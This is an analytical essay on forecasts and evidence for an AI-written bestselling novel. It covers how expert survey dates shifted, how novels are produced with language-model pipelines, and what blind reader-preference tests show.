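The forecast moved earlier by 12 to almost 25 years, depending on how the two surveys are compared. The often-quoted drop from 2059 to 2034, almost 25 years, uses the median parameters for both surveys. Averaging the curves gives a drop of about 15 years. In the fixed-probabilities group, the raw median answer fell from 30 years to 15, which moves the date 12 years earlier, from 2046 to 2034.

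The wording also changed between the surveys. The 2016 survey asked when it would be feasible for AI to write a text good enough for the list. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about "a novel that reaches" the list, and when someone would have achieved this and made it public. The newer wording excludes short stories and requires an actual place on the list, so it should produce later dates if people's views stay the same. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their milestones in general, and it strengthens the case that opinion shifted.

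They suggest that advances in language models may be the reason. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and Google's BERT, an influential early example, followed in 2018. This is plausible, but the survey did not ask people why they chose their dates.

Chance is another possible explanation, because the two samples are so small. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared the gap between the 2016 and 2019 curves with the gaps that arise when respondents are assigned to the two surveys at random. For the bestseller, the p-value was 0.055, meaning that if the survey year made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in 18. This falls just short of the usual 5 percent threshold. The result is too weak to support a precise claim about the size of the change, but it does not show that nothing changed.

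Following the same people over time would avoid comparing different samples. Zhang and colleagues contacted the 2016 respondents again, but only one person answered the bestseller question in both years. That person's estimate for an even chance went from 50 years in 2016 to 70 years in 2019, which moved the date from 2066 to 2089. This is the opposite of the overall trend, but a "panel" result based on one person is weak evidence of how forecasts changed.

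For the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues plot the bestseller dates on charts without printing the years. Their text lists the tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and the bestseller is not among them, so the aggregate forecast from the 2023 survey reaches a 50 percent chance by 2033 at the latest.

The researchers also tested whether answers had changed between the two survey rounds, using the fixed-probabilities group and leaving out the most extreme answers. Estimates for the bestseller were about 6 years earlier in the 2023 round, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.4 to 9.7 years. This was the largest shift towards the present among the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys. In the aggregate forecast, the average task moved only one year earlier. The 6-year figure describes raw answers from half of the sample, so subtracting it from an aggregate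 date would not give a reliable result.

The p-value for this change was 0.0038, the lowest for any of the 32 tasks. With that many tests, one or two p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, and seven did so here. The bestseller result would not pass a strict correction for 32 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0016. Still, the evidence for a real change is better than it was for 2016 to 2019, since the wording stayed the same and the samples were larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds, and many respondents must have seen a machine write passable prose for the first time. That may well be why the bestseller forecast moved more than the forecasts for tasks such as folding laundry, which hardly moved.

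Portfolio.hu gives no task dates for the December 2024 round, so the latest dates available for the bestseller are from 2023. They predate three years of progress in language models.

### What a shift in the date can show

A change in the date is evidence about what researchers believe. It is only indirect evidence about what machines can do, because respondents did not test any system before answering. If a new model impresses many researchers, the date may move a lot even if the model can't sustain a plot for 300 pages. The date may also stay the same while the technology improves, if most respondents don't follow work on machine-written fiction.

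Before attributing a change in the forecasts to a change in opinion, one has to rule out changes in the survey itself. The 2022 and 2023 rounds are the easiest to compare. The 2023 round covered more venues, but respondents from the original two venues held very similar views to the full sample where Grace and colleagues checked. Comparing either round with the 2019 survey is riskier because the wording, the fixed years and the preferred way of combining the curves all differ.

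The number of respondents matters just as much. With 27 people, each one contributes 3.7 percentage points to the average. If one person who was sure of a machine-written bestseller by 2049 had been replaced by someone sure it would take longer, the aggregate date would have been up to six years later, judging by the steepness of the 2016 curve. The opposite swap would have made it about three years earlier. With 250 respondents, such a swap would usually move the date by less than a year.

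Some forecasters should give later dates as time passes without a success, even if they have not changed their minds. If a forecaster's curve has a shape of 1, the chance of success is the same each year. If their estimate in 2016 was 33 years, it is still 33 years after three years without a success, so their date moves from 2049 to 2052. The delay is smaller for curves with a larger shape. When a date moves earlier despite this drift, opinion has shifted slightly more than the change in date suggests.

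A shift in the bestseller date is weak evidence of a shift in forecasts for human-level AI. Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast date for the bestseller moved at least a decade closer, while the date for human-level or high-level machine intelligence went from 2058 to 2060, under slightly different definitions. In the 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how early people expected the milestones and how early they expected human-level machine intelligence. Researchers who became more optimistic about machine-written novels may have seen them as a test of producing fluent text, with no bearing on other human work.

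The 50 percent date is only one part of the forecast. In the averaged 2016 curve, the middle half of the probability runs from 2030 to 2088. A machine-written bestseller in 2035 would fall within that range, even though it would come 14 years before the 50 percent date. One in 2026 would be more surprising, since neither the 2016 nor the 2019 curve had reached 25 percent by then under either method, though the respondents as a group still gave it some chance.

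## How novels are written with language models

A chatbot asked for a novel in a single message usually returns something much too short. In *I asked AI to write a novel. It’s not so bad*, Corn (2026) describes giving Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a seven-sentence premise and getting 6,000 words back. *StoryScope* (2026) asked five models for more than 10,000 stories each, with requested lengths averaging about 6,200 words. Three of the models wrote about half that much. The most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came within 10 percent of the requested length in only 38 percent of its stories.

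People who want a whole novel therefore work in stages. They choose a premise, turn it into characters and a chapter outline, draft the chapters while keeping a record of the plot, and revise the result. A South African romance writer with the pen name Coral Hart explained her procedure to the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months*. She says she has published more than 370 books this way since February 2025. Chau Minh Pham, Yapei Chang and Mohit Iyyer built a research version, the University of Maryland's *Autofiction*, and published its code.

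### Premise and outline

Hart defines the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines before a model writes any prose. She says that if she only told a chatbot to write a book, she would get "a flaming dumpster fire of trash", because the model would have nothing to work with.

Variety is another reason for a person to supply the premise. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews research which found that models reuse plot elements across stories, while plots by human writers rarely recur. One study in that review found that larger models sometimes vary less than smaller ones, so better models may not fix this. The repetition is visible only across multiple books, so it matters to someone who publishes hundreds but less to the bestseller milestone, which needs only one.

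A model can also choose the story. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), a study of how to detect machine-written books, the prompt for an outline specifies only a length, some genres and a century. This is close to "unaided" writing, but nothing in the prompt steers the model away from its usual plots.

There is some evidence that a fuller plan prevents mistakes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to find contradictions. Most models contradicted themselves more often when the prompt gave only a minimal plot than when it included an outline, an opening, or a beginning and an end.

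The next choice is whether the outline can change during drafting. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) has the model write a title, a description and a target length for every chapter, then freezes the plan. A frozen plan controls the length and guarantees an ending, but a good idea in chapter 3 can't change the plan for chapter 20.

Some researchers train a model to plan instead of relying on instructions. The model in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) learned to plan from public-domain books, but most of the 360 test prompts were for modern stories. Public-domain books avoid copyright problems, but they are poor examples of how to pace a current thriller.

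### Drafting

Drafting has changed more than any other step. In the early 2010s, programmers wrote code that assembled novels for National Novel Generation Month. Smithsonian Magazine's *Computers Write Novels Faster Than You Do* quotes the judgment that reading a whole one was "more a feat of endurance" than a sign of a good story. Early language models wrote better sentences but could not keep a story coherent. In *Can You Vibe-Code a Novel?*, a novelist who had tested one of Google's models recalls that its writing stopped making sense once its context window (the text a model can take in at one time) was full, which happened within a very short story.

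Hart needed two or three prompts for each paragraph when she began, but she now drafts a whole book "in one sequence". According to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*, one of her programs produced a complete novel in about 45 minutes while she talked to a reporter.

That sequence is probably an automated series of requests rather than one long answer. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words in a single answer, only 21 percent of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 percent by GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20 percent of the target. If the model writes chapter by chapter, a program can count the words in each chapter and send any that miss their target length back to the model.

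A language model can draft chapters one after another or all at once. Autofiction drafts them in parallel, which is faster, but no chapter can then account for details introduced in another. To limit inconsistencies, the planning stage produces a style guide and a continuity sheet. For most books, both are among the files in Autofiction's *Artifacts*.

The choice of model also matters. Hart finds ChatGPT good at dialogue and terrible at prose, Claude good at structure and poor at intimate scenes, and Grok best for explicit ones. iAfrica reports that she relies mainly on Claude. The Autofiction team also prefers Claude for outlines and drafts, and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for most of the revision. These preferences could change with the next release.

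Further training on fiction improves the writing of smaller models, at least. *POLARIS* (2026) trained a small model that scored 12.3 out of 20 for compelling plots. A general model of the same size scored 9.8, and the much more capable GPT-5.4 scored 16.2. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for text that scores well, to teach a model to continue a story from the middle of a scene. In a blind comparison, the trained model's continuations beat those of the model before this training by 19 to 1. However, continuing a scene in an established voice is much easier than inventing a novel.

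Drafts written by language models typically lack tension. Hart told the New York Times that a chatbot asked for a love scene usually jumps to the climax, whereas romance readers want a slow build-up. She also complains of stock phrases, such as "hammering hearts" and lovers who always end up "tangled in the sheets". The lack of tension may partly come from following instructions too readily, because suspense depends on delaying the event that the outline calls for. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) tries to steer a story by estimating how readers would respond at each point, but it uses language models in place of readers, so it may reproduce the models' own taste.

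### A record of the plot

Every new chapter has to agree with all the earlier ones, so the number of possible contradictions grows faster than the book. The model could reread everything before each chapter, but that takes more and more computation as the book grows. The simplest alternative is a running summary, as in *Who Wrote the Book?*, where the model condenses the story so far whenever the summary gets too long. Each rewrite can lose a seemingly minor detail that a later chapter may need, such as who has the key to the cellar.

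Wan and Chen replace the summary with three lists. The first describes each character's current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. The second contains past events that the outline doesn't mention. The third contains unresolved plot threads, such as an unexplained clue. Before writing a chapter, the model reads the outline and the lists, and it can search or reread earlier chapters. Afterwards it updates the lists and crosses off any threads that the chapter resolved.

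They compared this record with a running summary and had another model count contradictions in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story. The figures are contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Model and type of record | 10,000-word stories | 100,000-word stories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running summary | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three lists | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, running summary | 6.7 | 9.4 |
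| GPT-5.6 Luna, three lists | 6.8 | 7.2 |

For the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lists made no real difference in short stories but cut contradictions by almost a quarter in novel-length ones. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the lists raised the contradiction rate from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters raised it to 9.8. The full procedure costs about $1.32 for a 100,000-word story, slightly less than the running summary.

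Seven contradictions per 10,000 words would mean about 70 in a 100,000-word novel, but the count depends heavily on which model does the counting. On a measure that both studies use, Li and colleagues found 0.11 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5, while Wan and Chen found 5.4 for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna writing in a single answer. The newer model is unlikely to be almost 50 times worse. Most of the gap probably arises because Li and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, while Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The figures are useful for comparing methods within one study, but they don't show how many mistakes a reader would notice.

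Wan and Chen also found that the judge missed more errors in longer stories. When it read complete stories, the rate of errors it reported fell by roughly 40 percent between 20,000 and 50,000 words and was lower still at 100,000, even though the writing had not improved. They therefore counted errors only at the end of each story.

The kinds of mistake are more consistent. Li and colleagues found that errors of fact and timeline were the most common, and that errors tended to appear around the middle of a story. Hart gives similar examples, including dropped plot threads and characters whose eye colour changes.

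### Revision by models

Hart says first drafts are generally not good, and her system uses AI for most of the editing. It runs the draft through AI once for "developmental edits", which deal with the story as a whole, and again for continuity, flat middles and unfinished character arcs. Mediafax's *O romancieră a scris 371 de cărți în 20 de luni*, a Romanian account that draws on Le Figaro, also describes a model doing most of the editing, but puts continuity in the first pass and style in the second.

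Autofiction's revision is more elaborate. Models review each chapter, then the full book, and then check the chapters against each other. Other model runs use the findings to revise the text, and the cycle can repeat. The Maryland team designed the reviews to catch weak causality, repetitive scenes, flat dialogue and prose that is too regular. An 18-chapter novel with two revision cycles takes about 200 separate jobs and costs $120 to $250. That is roughly a hundred times as much as Wan and Chen's procedure, which has no comparable review of the whole book.

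Repeated wording is the easiest fault to correct, because a program can count it. Autofiction's audit searches the manuscript for recurring patterns and doesn't rely on the model's memory. Such a search would have been useful for *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that some readers suspected of being machine-written. The Week reports that "sharp" or "sharply" appears 159 times in its 247 pages, and that readers also noticed how often it groups things in threes. (The author says that an acquaintance who edited the book used AI.)

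Weak scenes are harder to correct, because the system needs a way to tell whether a new version is better. Spokes Wiki's *autonovel* describes a pipeline from the AI company Nous Research that keeps a draft chapter if it scores above 6.0 and otherwise tries again. This works only if the scores are reliable. *POLARIS* tested two judge models by showing them pairs of stories in both orders. For stories that a judge had scored within five points of each other, one model gave the same verdict in both orders 31 percent of the time and the other 58 percent. For stories scored at least 60 points apart, the rates were 87 and 99 percent. Model judges can therefore reject a terrible chapter, but they are much less reliable at choosing between two decent ones, which later rounds of revision require.

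Human judgement would be better, but reading whole novels takes a long time. In *MultiGhostBench* (2026), two volunteers assessed each machine-written book from five sampled passages. They could judge the prose but had little chance of noticing if an ending contradicted chapter 2.

### The human proofreader

At the end of Hart's procedure, a person reads the book, removes any "AI tells that have slipped through" and does some rewriting. A reader may also notice faults that a model misses. Sonia Rompoti, a psychologist who writes romances with AI, told the Times that her plus-size heroines kept turning into caricatures. In one scene, a chair groaned when the heroine sat down.

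Skipping this step can be embarrassing. In May 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Prompts Left in Print?*, readers found what looked like AI prompts and revision notes in novels by three romance authors. A passage in *Darkhollow Academy*, one of the novels, mentioned rewriting a scene to imitate another author's style, and reading the book through before publication would presumably have caught it.

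### How much of the novel is human work

| Step | Hart | Autofiction | Corn | Wan and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | Human | Human | Human | Prompt from a benchmark |
| Characters and outline | Human | Model | Model, from a premise that gives the whole plot | Model |
| Draft | Models | Models | Model | Model |
| Revision | Models | Models | Model, after one request for a longer book | Model, factual corrections only |
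| Final reading | Human, with some rewriting | No human editing | None | None |

The human share of Hart's books depends on whether one counts words or decisions. Assuming a 50,000-word novel with 30 chapters, each outlined in 100 words, she would write a 3,000-word plan and models would still write nearly all of the published text. But she would have decided who the characters are, what happens to them and in what order. Her output also limits how much human work each book can get. By her count, she has published 371 books in 20 months, or about one every 40 hours. That leaves time for an outline and a careful reading, but hardly any for rewriting whole chapters, unless she has a lot of help.

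An earlier book divided the work in a similar way. In *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip Hop* (2025), Stephen Marche recalls that his short murder mystery *Death of an Author* had to be 95 percent computer-generated, but he worked out the plot himself. The review *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels* called it the best example yet of great writing with a language model. The 95 percent refers to the words and doesn't count the plot, which is a large part of what makes a murder mystery work.

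Books like Hart's and Marche's count as joint works for the bestseller milestone because a person devised the plots. They are still good evidence that models can write publishable prose from a detailed plan.

Autofiction's novels come much closer to being unaided. The team wrote premises, adjusted prompts, fixed technical failures and restarted some runs, but did not edit the text. Work on the prompts is arguably part of building the machine, which the survey allows a lab up to a year to do. But reading a novel's draft and changing the prompts to repair it would count as help with that novel. A small number of the books also needed manual intervention, and the team has published separate records for those. Anyone citing an Autofiction novel as unaided should check these records first.

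### Novels from a short instruction

Several people have documented novel-length texts that a model wrote from a short instruction with almost no further help. Corn, for example, pointed out that his 6,000 words were too few. Claude offered to expand them, and he replied, "Please do that." Several minutes later he had 48,000 words in 41 chapters. Claude had invented the hero's daughter, the plots of his rejected novels and a cat called Bellow. Corn judged that the book "isn't so bad", although his premise had already supplied the story from the first rejection to the final bestseller.

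Hobbyists report longer books. In *Autonomous Writer*, a forum user claims to have produced a 122,000-word novel in two hours for about $20, without editing it or knowing anything about writing novels. In *i let ai write three complete novels* (2026), a Substack writer describes a program that feeds a model its own summaries and keeps writing without human help. Both accounts come from the people who built the systems, so they are better evidence that a machine can finish a novel than that anyone would enjoy it. Wan and Chen's 100,000-word stories have the same limitation, since only a language model graded them.

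Autofiction has the best-documented reader reactions. *AutoFiction*, a workshop paper on the project, reports early feedback on a collection of 41 books. Readers found interesting ideas and descriptions but complained of poor coherence over long stretches, repeated concepts, distracting details and weak dialogue. The pipeline's reviews are supposed to catch several of these faults. Many of the books came from earlier versions of the pipeline that may have lacked some of the stages, so the complaints may be partly out of date.

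## What readers prefer in blind tests

Readers of the Autofiction novels complained about coherence and dialogue, but their comments don't show whether they would have enjoyed a human author's novel more. A blind test can show this, because readers compare human and machine writing without knowing which is which. Nearly all blind tests so far have used texts that take a few minutes to read. General readers now tend to prefer the machine's version. In the largest experiment with trained writers as judges, the judges preferred the machine's version only after the model had extra training.

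### How the design affects the result

A blind test is hard to interpret if the writer and the model have different tasks. If a novelist chooses her own subject and a model gets a one-line prompt, readers may prefer the novelist's story because of its subject. Giving both the same prompt removes this problem, but a detailed prompt supplies some of what a writer would otherwise have to invent. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) told both writers and models what happens in each passage, so the comparison did not penalize models that are poor at inventing plots.

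Story length can matter even more. In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) reports a test of eight stories of about 350 words, four by ChatGPT and four by himself and three other novelists. Visitors to his blog rated ChatGPT's stories higher on average, and one of them came first. Lawrence chose such short stories because he expected a close result. He thinks the humans would have won every time with 20,000-word novellas.

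The choice of human opponents also affects the result. Lawrence's four had sold around 15 million books between them, but they write long novels and rarely very short stories, so beating them at that length is weaker evidence than it sounds. *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, objects that most of the eight stories were bad, whoever wrote them. Using few texts also weakens a test. In Farrell (2026), *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, 20 people read two ChatGPT-4o stories and one by Alberto Moravia, so a preference either way might be a reaction to that particular Moravia story.

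Expert and general readers look for different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked judges to explain their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. General readers are the better judges for the bestseller milestone, since a book can't become a bestseller without them. But people who are paid to read short passages may value ease of reading more than they would in a novel they picked themselves.

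Researchers also have to decide whether to ask readers to pick between two texts or to rate them. Paired choices pick up small differences well, but a reader who slightly prefers one text counts the same as a reader who loves it. Ratings record how much people liked a text, but one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, so a study in which each person rates a single story needs many participants.

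Readers in a blind test may still recognise typical machine phrasing and mark a text down because they think a machine wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained writers were less likely to choose a passage from an ordinary prompted model if detection software scored it as machine-written. Clichés accounted for about 16 percent of this effect. It is hard to say whether the writers disliked the clichés themselves or took them as a sign of machine writing.

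### Fine-tuned models against trained writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They paid the writers $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words imitating one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

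The 28 writers then judged pairs of excerpts, though never their own. So did 516 college-educated people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Together they made 10,920 judgments. The table shows how often each group chose the machine's excerpt.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | about 29% | 74% |
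| MFA-trained writers | Which is better written? | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | about 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | about 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues give percentages for the fine-tuned models. For the prompted models they give odds ratios, from which the table's figures are calculated. Each ratio divides the odds that a reader selects the machine's excerpt by the odds that a reader selects the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. For example, the ratio for general readers on the quality of fine-tuned writing is 5.42. This corresponds to a win rate of about 70 percent, because odds of 70 to 30 are 2.33, and the square of 2.33 is about 5.4. Treating 5.42 as ordinary odds would give a win rate of 84 percent, which is too high.

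Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference for human writing, while general readers already favoured the prompted models on quality. The fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, with a statistically significant lead for 21, so a few easily imitated authors don't explain the reversal. Fine-tuning also removed most of the machine phrasing. One detector identified 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones.

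The human excerpts came from MFA writers imitating Han Kang, so the experiment doesn't show that readers prefer a machine to Han Kang herself. Readers might have preferred her own prose to both. Imitation is also an unusual task for writers whose training encourages an individual voice. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so the result depends on 30 machine excerpts, each paired with three human ones.

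Chakrabarty and Dhillon report the same kind of test with 28 expert judges and 131 general readers. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of cases when the models were only prompted, but preferred the machine's text in 62 percent after the models were fine-tuned. These figures are higher than those in the table, perhaps because they count the majority verdict on each pair. If three judges each independently have a 58 percent chance of choosing a text, a majority will choose it 62 percent of the time. The two papers share so much of their design, including 28 expert writers and 50 authors, that the second is not an independent replication.

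General readers hardly agreed about the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts. Their agreement was 0.12, compared with 0.67 among the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A 70 percent preference among general readers is therefore an average over very different tastes.

### Earlier tests and newer models

Professional writers also outscored prompted models in a creativity test that Chakrabarty and others published in 2024. Prompted models still lost to trained writers in the 2025 experiment, so the change in the experts' verdict came from fine-tuning. The models in that experiment date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the expert comparison with 2026 models.

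General readers had already shown a preference for machine writing in poetry. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-expert readers liked ChatGPT's poems better than those of well-known poets, and often thought ChatGPT's poems were written by humans. They suggest that ChatGPT's poems were simpler and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. According to Smithsonian Magazine, one participant complained that lines by T. S. Eliot made no sense and could not come from someone with feelings. This is good evidence that many people prefer easy poems to hard ones, but it may not apply to bestselling novels, few of which are hard in that way.

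The results for stories have shifted. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), Haoran Chu described AI as consistent and logical but weaker than people at writing engaging stories. Down To Earth reports that in what appears to be the same research, over 2,000 people took part in three experiments and generally found the human stories more "transporting". Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found the opposite in a 2026 study that gave each of 1,682 people one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement.

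The difference may be due to better models or to different stories, and three on each side is a small number. Lawrence's two tests, run two years apart, give a closer comparison over time. In the earlier test, the human authors did better overall, although the scores overlapped. He warns that neither test was scientifically rigorous.

The largest blind comparison is a New York Times quiz taken by more than 86,000 readers, 54 percent of whom preferred the AI-written passages. SmarterX reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them. The human passages came from three novelists (Hilary Mantel, Ursula K. Le Guin and Cormac McCarthy), the poet Elizabeth Bishop and the astronomer Carl Sagan. These writers are far stronger than those in the other tests, but the passages were only a few sentences long, and two of the five writers are not mainly known for fiction.

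Readers also struggle to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a story. Weisberg's team gave 905 more people a human and a machine story on similar themes. About 40 percent correctly identified which was which in one experiment and 52 percent in another, according to Arab48's *القرّاء يفضّلون قصص "تشات جي بي تي" رغم تحيّزهم للكتّاب* (2026). Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that people who knew AI systems well did noticeably better. It also describes a dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, in which online readers and a detector flagged three of the five winning entries as AI-generated. If they were right, machine stories beat human ones before expert judges in a real competition, but the case is weak evidence because a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

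### What 60 choices out of 100 show

Suppose readers make 100 paired choices and pick the machine's text 60 times. The usual 95 percent confidence interval, which shows the range of true preferences that fit the result reasonably well, is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

or roughly 50 to 70 percent. A more exact method gives 49.7 to 69.7 percent, which just includes an even split. The result is therefore borderline evidence that readers prefer the machine's text at all, and it also fits a preference of more than two to one.

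If 60 of 100 choices in a blind test favour the machine's text, that is some evidence that readers prefer it, and much stronger evidence that it is not clearly worse than the human text. If readers chose the machine's text only 40 percent of the time in the long run, it would get 60 or more of 100 choices in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. This matters for the bestseller milestone because a machine's text can be good enough without beating the human one.

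The calculation assumes 100 independent choices. If ten readers made ten choices each, one reader who dislikes the machine's style could affect ten of the 100 choices. With a correlation of 0.2 between choices by the same reader, the 100 choices provide about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to 44 to 76 percent. Chakrabarty and colleagues adjust for repeated choices by the same reader, as should any study that gives each person several pairs.

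Adding more readers doesn't make up for testing too few texts. If all 100 choices are between the same two stories, the result is only about those two stories. The sampling error in the New York Times quiz is well under one percentage point, but using a different handful of passages could have changed the 54 percent result by much more.

Small tests can easily miss a difference in what readers prefer. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. They chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons (68 percent) when reading closely and in 19 of 30 (63 percent) when reading for immersion. If the choices are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 64 to 71 percent and 46 to 81 percent. Only the larger set shows a clear preference, because the interval for the smaller set includes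 50 percent.

### When readers know that a machine wrote it

In most experiments, people like a text less if they believe a machine wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read text by ChatGPT, and some were told that AI had written it or helped write it. This disclosure lowered ratings by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the drop in ratings. Readers seemed to regard the texts as less authentic.

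Some researchers use false labels to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. In the Villanova study, readers scored a story higher if they believed a person had written it, whether or not this was true. The average penalty Raj and colleagues found for an AI label is about as large as the machine's lead in the Villanova study, so a labelled machine story might score about the same as a labelled human one. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and participants.

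*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels in an experiment with 254 people and stories of about 200 words. Stories with a human label averaged 4.72 and those with an AI label 4.52, a gap of about 4 percent, which is close to the average in the larger project. If the three groups were of equal size, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 in favour of the AI label to 0.6 in favour of the human one. That range includes a penalty of 6 percent, so the study was probably too small to show whether labels affect ratings.

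People may also rate a story lower without acting differently. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI, and asked how much money or work they would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessment of the content but did not change how long they read or how much they were willing to give. However, both groups had already started the story, and a label may matter more to someone choosing a book.

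A model's score is a poor substitute for a blind test with people. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), labels shifted evaluations in favour of supposedly human work by 13.7 percentage points for human judges and 34.3 points for AI models. In the translation study, all the automatic measures, including model judges, gave higher scores to the machine translations that readers liked less.

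The ESPAI milestone describes the text and doesn't mention what readers know about its author. Blind tests are therefore the right evidence for the milestone, while the way readers react to an "AI-written" label matters more for predicting whether a book openly written by AI would sell.

### Whether machine stories are all alike

Most blind tests show each reader only a few stories, so they could miss a fault that appears when someone reads many. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took prompts and human stories from r/WritingPrompts, an online forum where people post story ideas for others to write. They had ten models write stories for the same kind of prompt, then had people and software judge how similar the narratives were. The machine stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, and the most advanced models in particular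 tended towards a generic, average story.

The researchers tried telling the models what to avoid and raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. Neither helped much, so changing the words is apparently not enough to change the plot.

Other studies describe the typical plot of AI-written stories. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports that the machine stories in *StoryScope* over-explain their themes and keep to one tidy storyline, while human stories are more morally ambiguous and handle time in more complex ways. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), popular Chinese models kept producing stories in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. *Echoes in AI* (2025) links abrupt endings, which leave suspenseful parts of the plot unresolved, to hasty pacing.

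Even attentive judges can overlook what AI-written stories have in common. The writer Gwern observed that many entries in a 2026 contest for AI-written fiction could be read as allegories about powerless AI systems that deserve more freedom, and that most judges hadn't noticed this while reading the semifinalists. The user networked quotes this observation in an online discussion of the contest, *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*.

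The bestseller milestone needs only one book, so similarity among machine-written novels is a minor handicap, particularly in thrillers and romances, whose readers expect a familiar structure. The rushed endings are a more serious problem because they can spoil a novel even for someone who has never read another machine-written book.

### Excerpts and whole novels

These results could mean that machines already write well enough for a bestseller list. General readers prefer their prose to that of trained writers, and the New York Times quiz compared it with the work of much stronger writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short excerpt isolates the voice and quality that a writer must sustain in any longer work. They add that people also write novels piece by piece, so a good excerpt is a meaningful building block.

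Mauk objects to the quiz in *a simple question about ai and art* because readers buy books, not paragraphs. Readers can judge the sentences in a 450-word excerpt, but it is half a percent of a 90,000-word novel, too little to tell whether a murderer's motive makes sense or the middle drags. Mauk also suspects that clear prose and simple rhetorical devices appeal more in an isolated paragraph than in a longer work.

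Good prose makes a good novel more likely, but the plot also has to hold together. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the models of the time could not balance coherence, quality and plot over thousands of words without help. Interviewed in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), one of the researchers calls coherence across a whole book "the bigger challenge" and says the team is studying longer prose next. He expects models to copy an author's voice at length before they can write a strong novel without guidance.

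The excerpt objection is weaker if the milestone is read literally, because a short story would also count. The Villanova participants read complete stories and liked the machine's better. But the study lacked a comparison with stories of bestseller quality, and beating three human stories doesn't show how good those stories were.

Another objection is that the book most readers prefer won't necessarily sell best. Suppose 100,000 people sample two novels. Everyone finds the first pleasant, and 1 percent buy it. The second irritates 90 percent, but half of the rest love it enough to buy it. The first novel would win about 90 percent of paired choices but sell only 1,000 copies, while the second would sell 5,000. A book can become a bestseller even if only a small share of the reading public wants it badly, and a paired test doesn't measure the strength of that desire.

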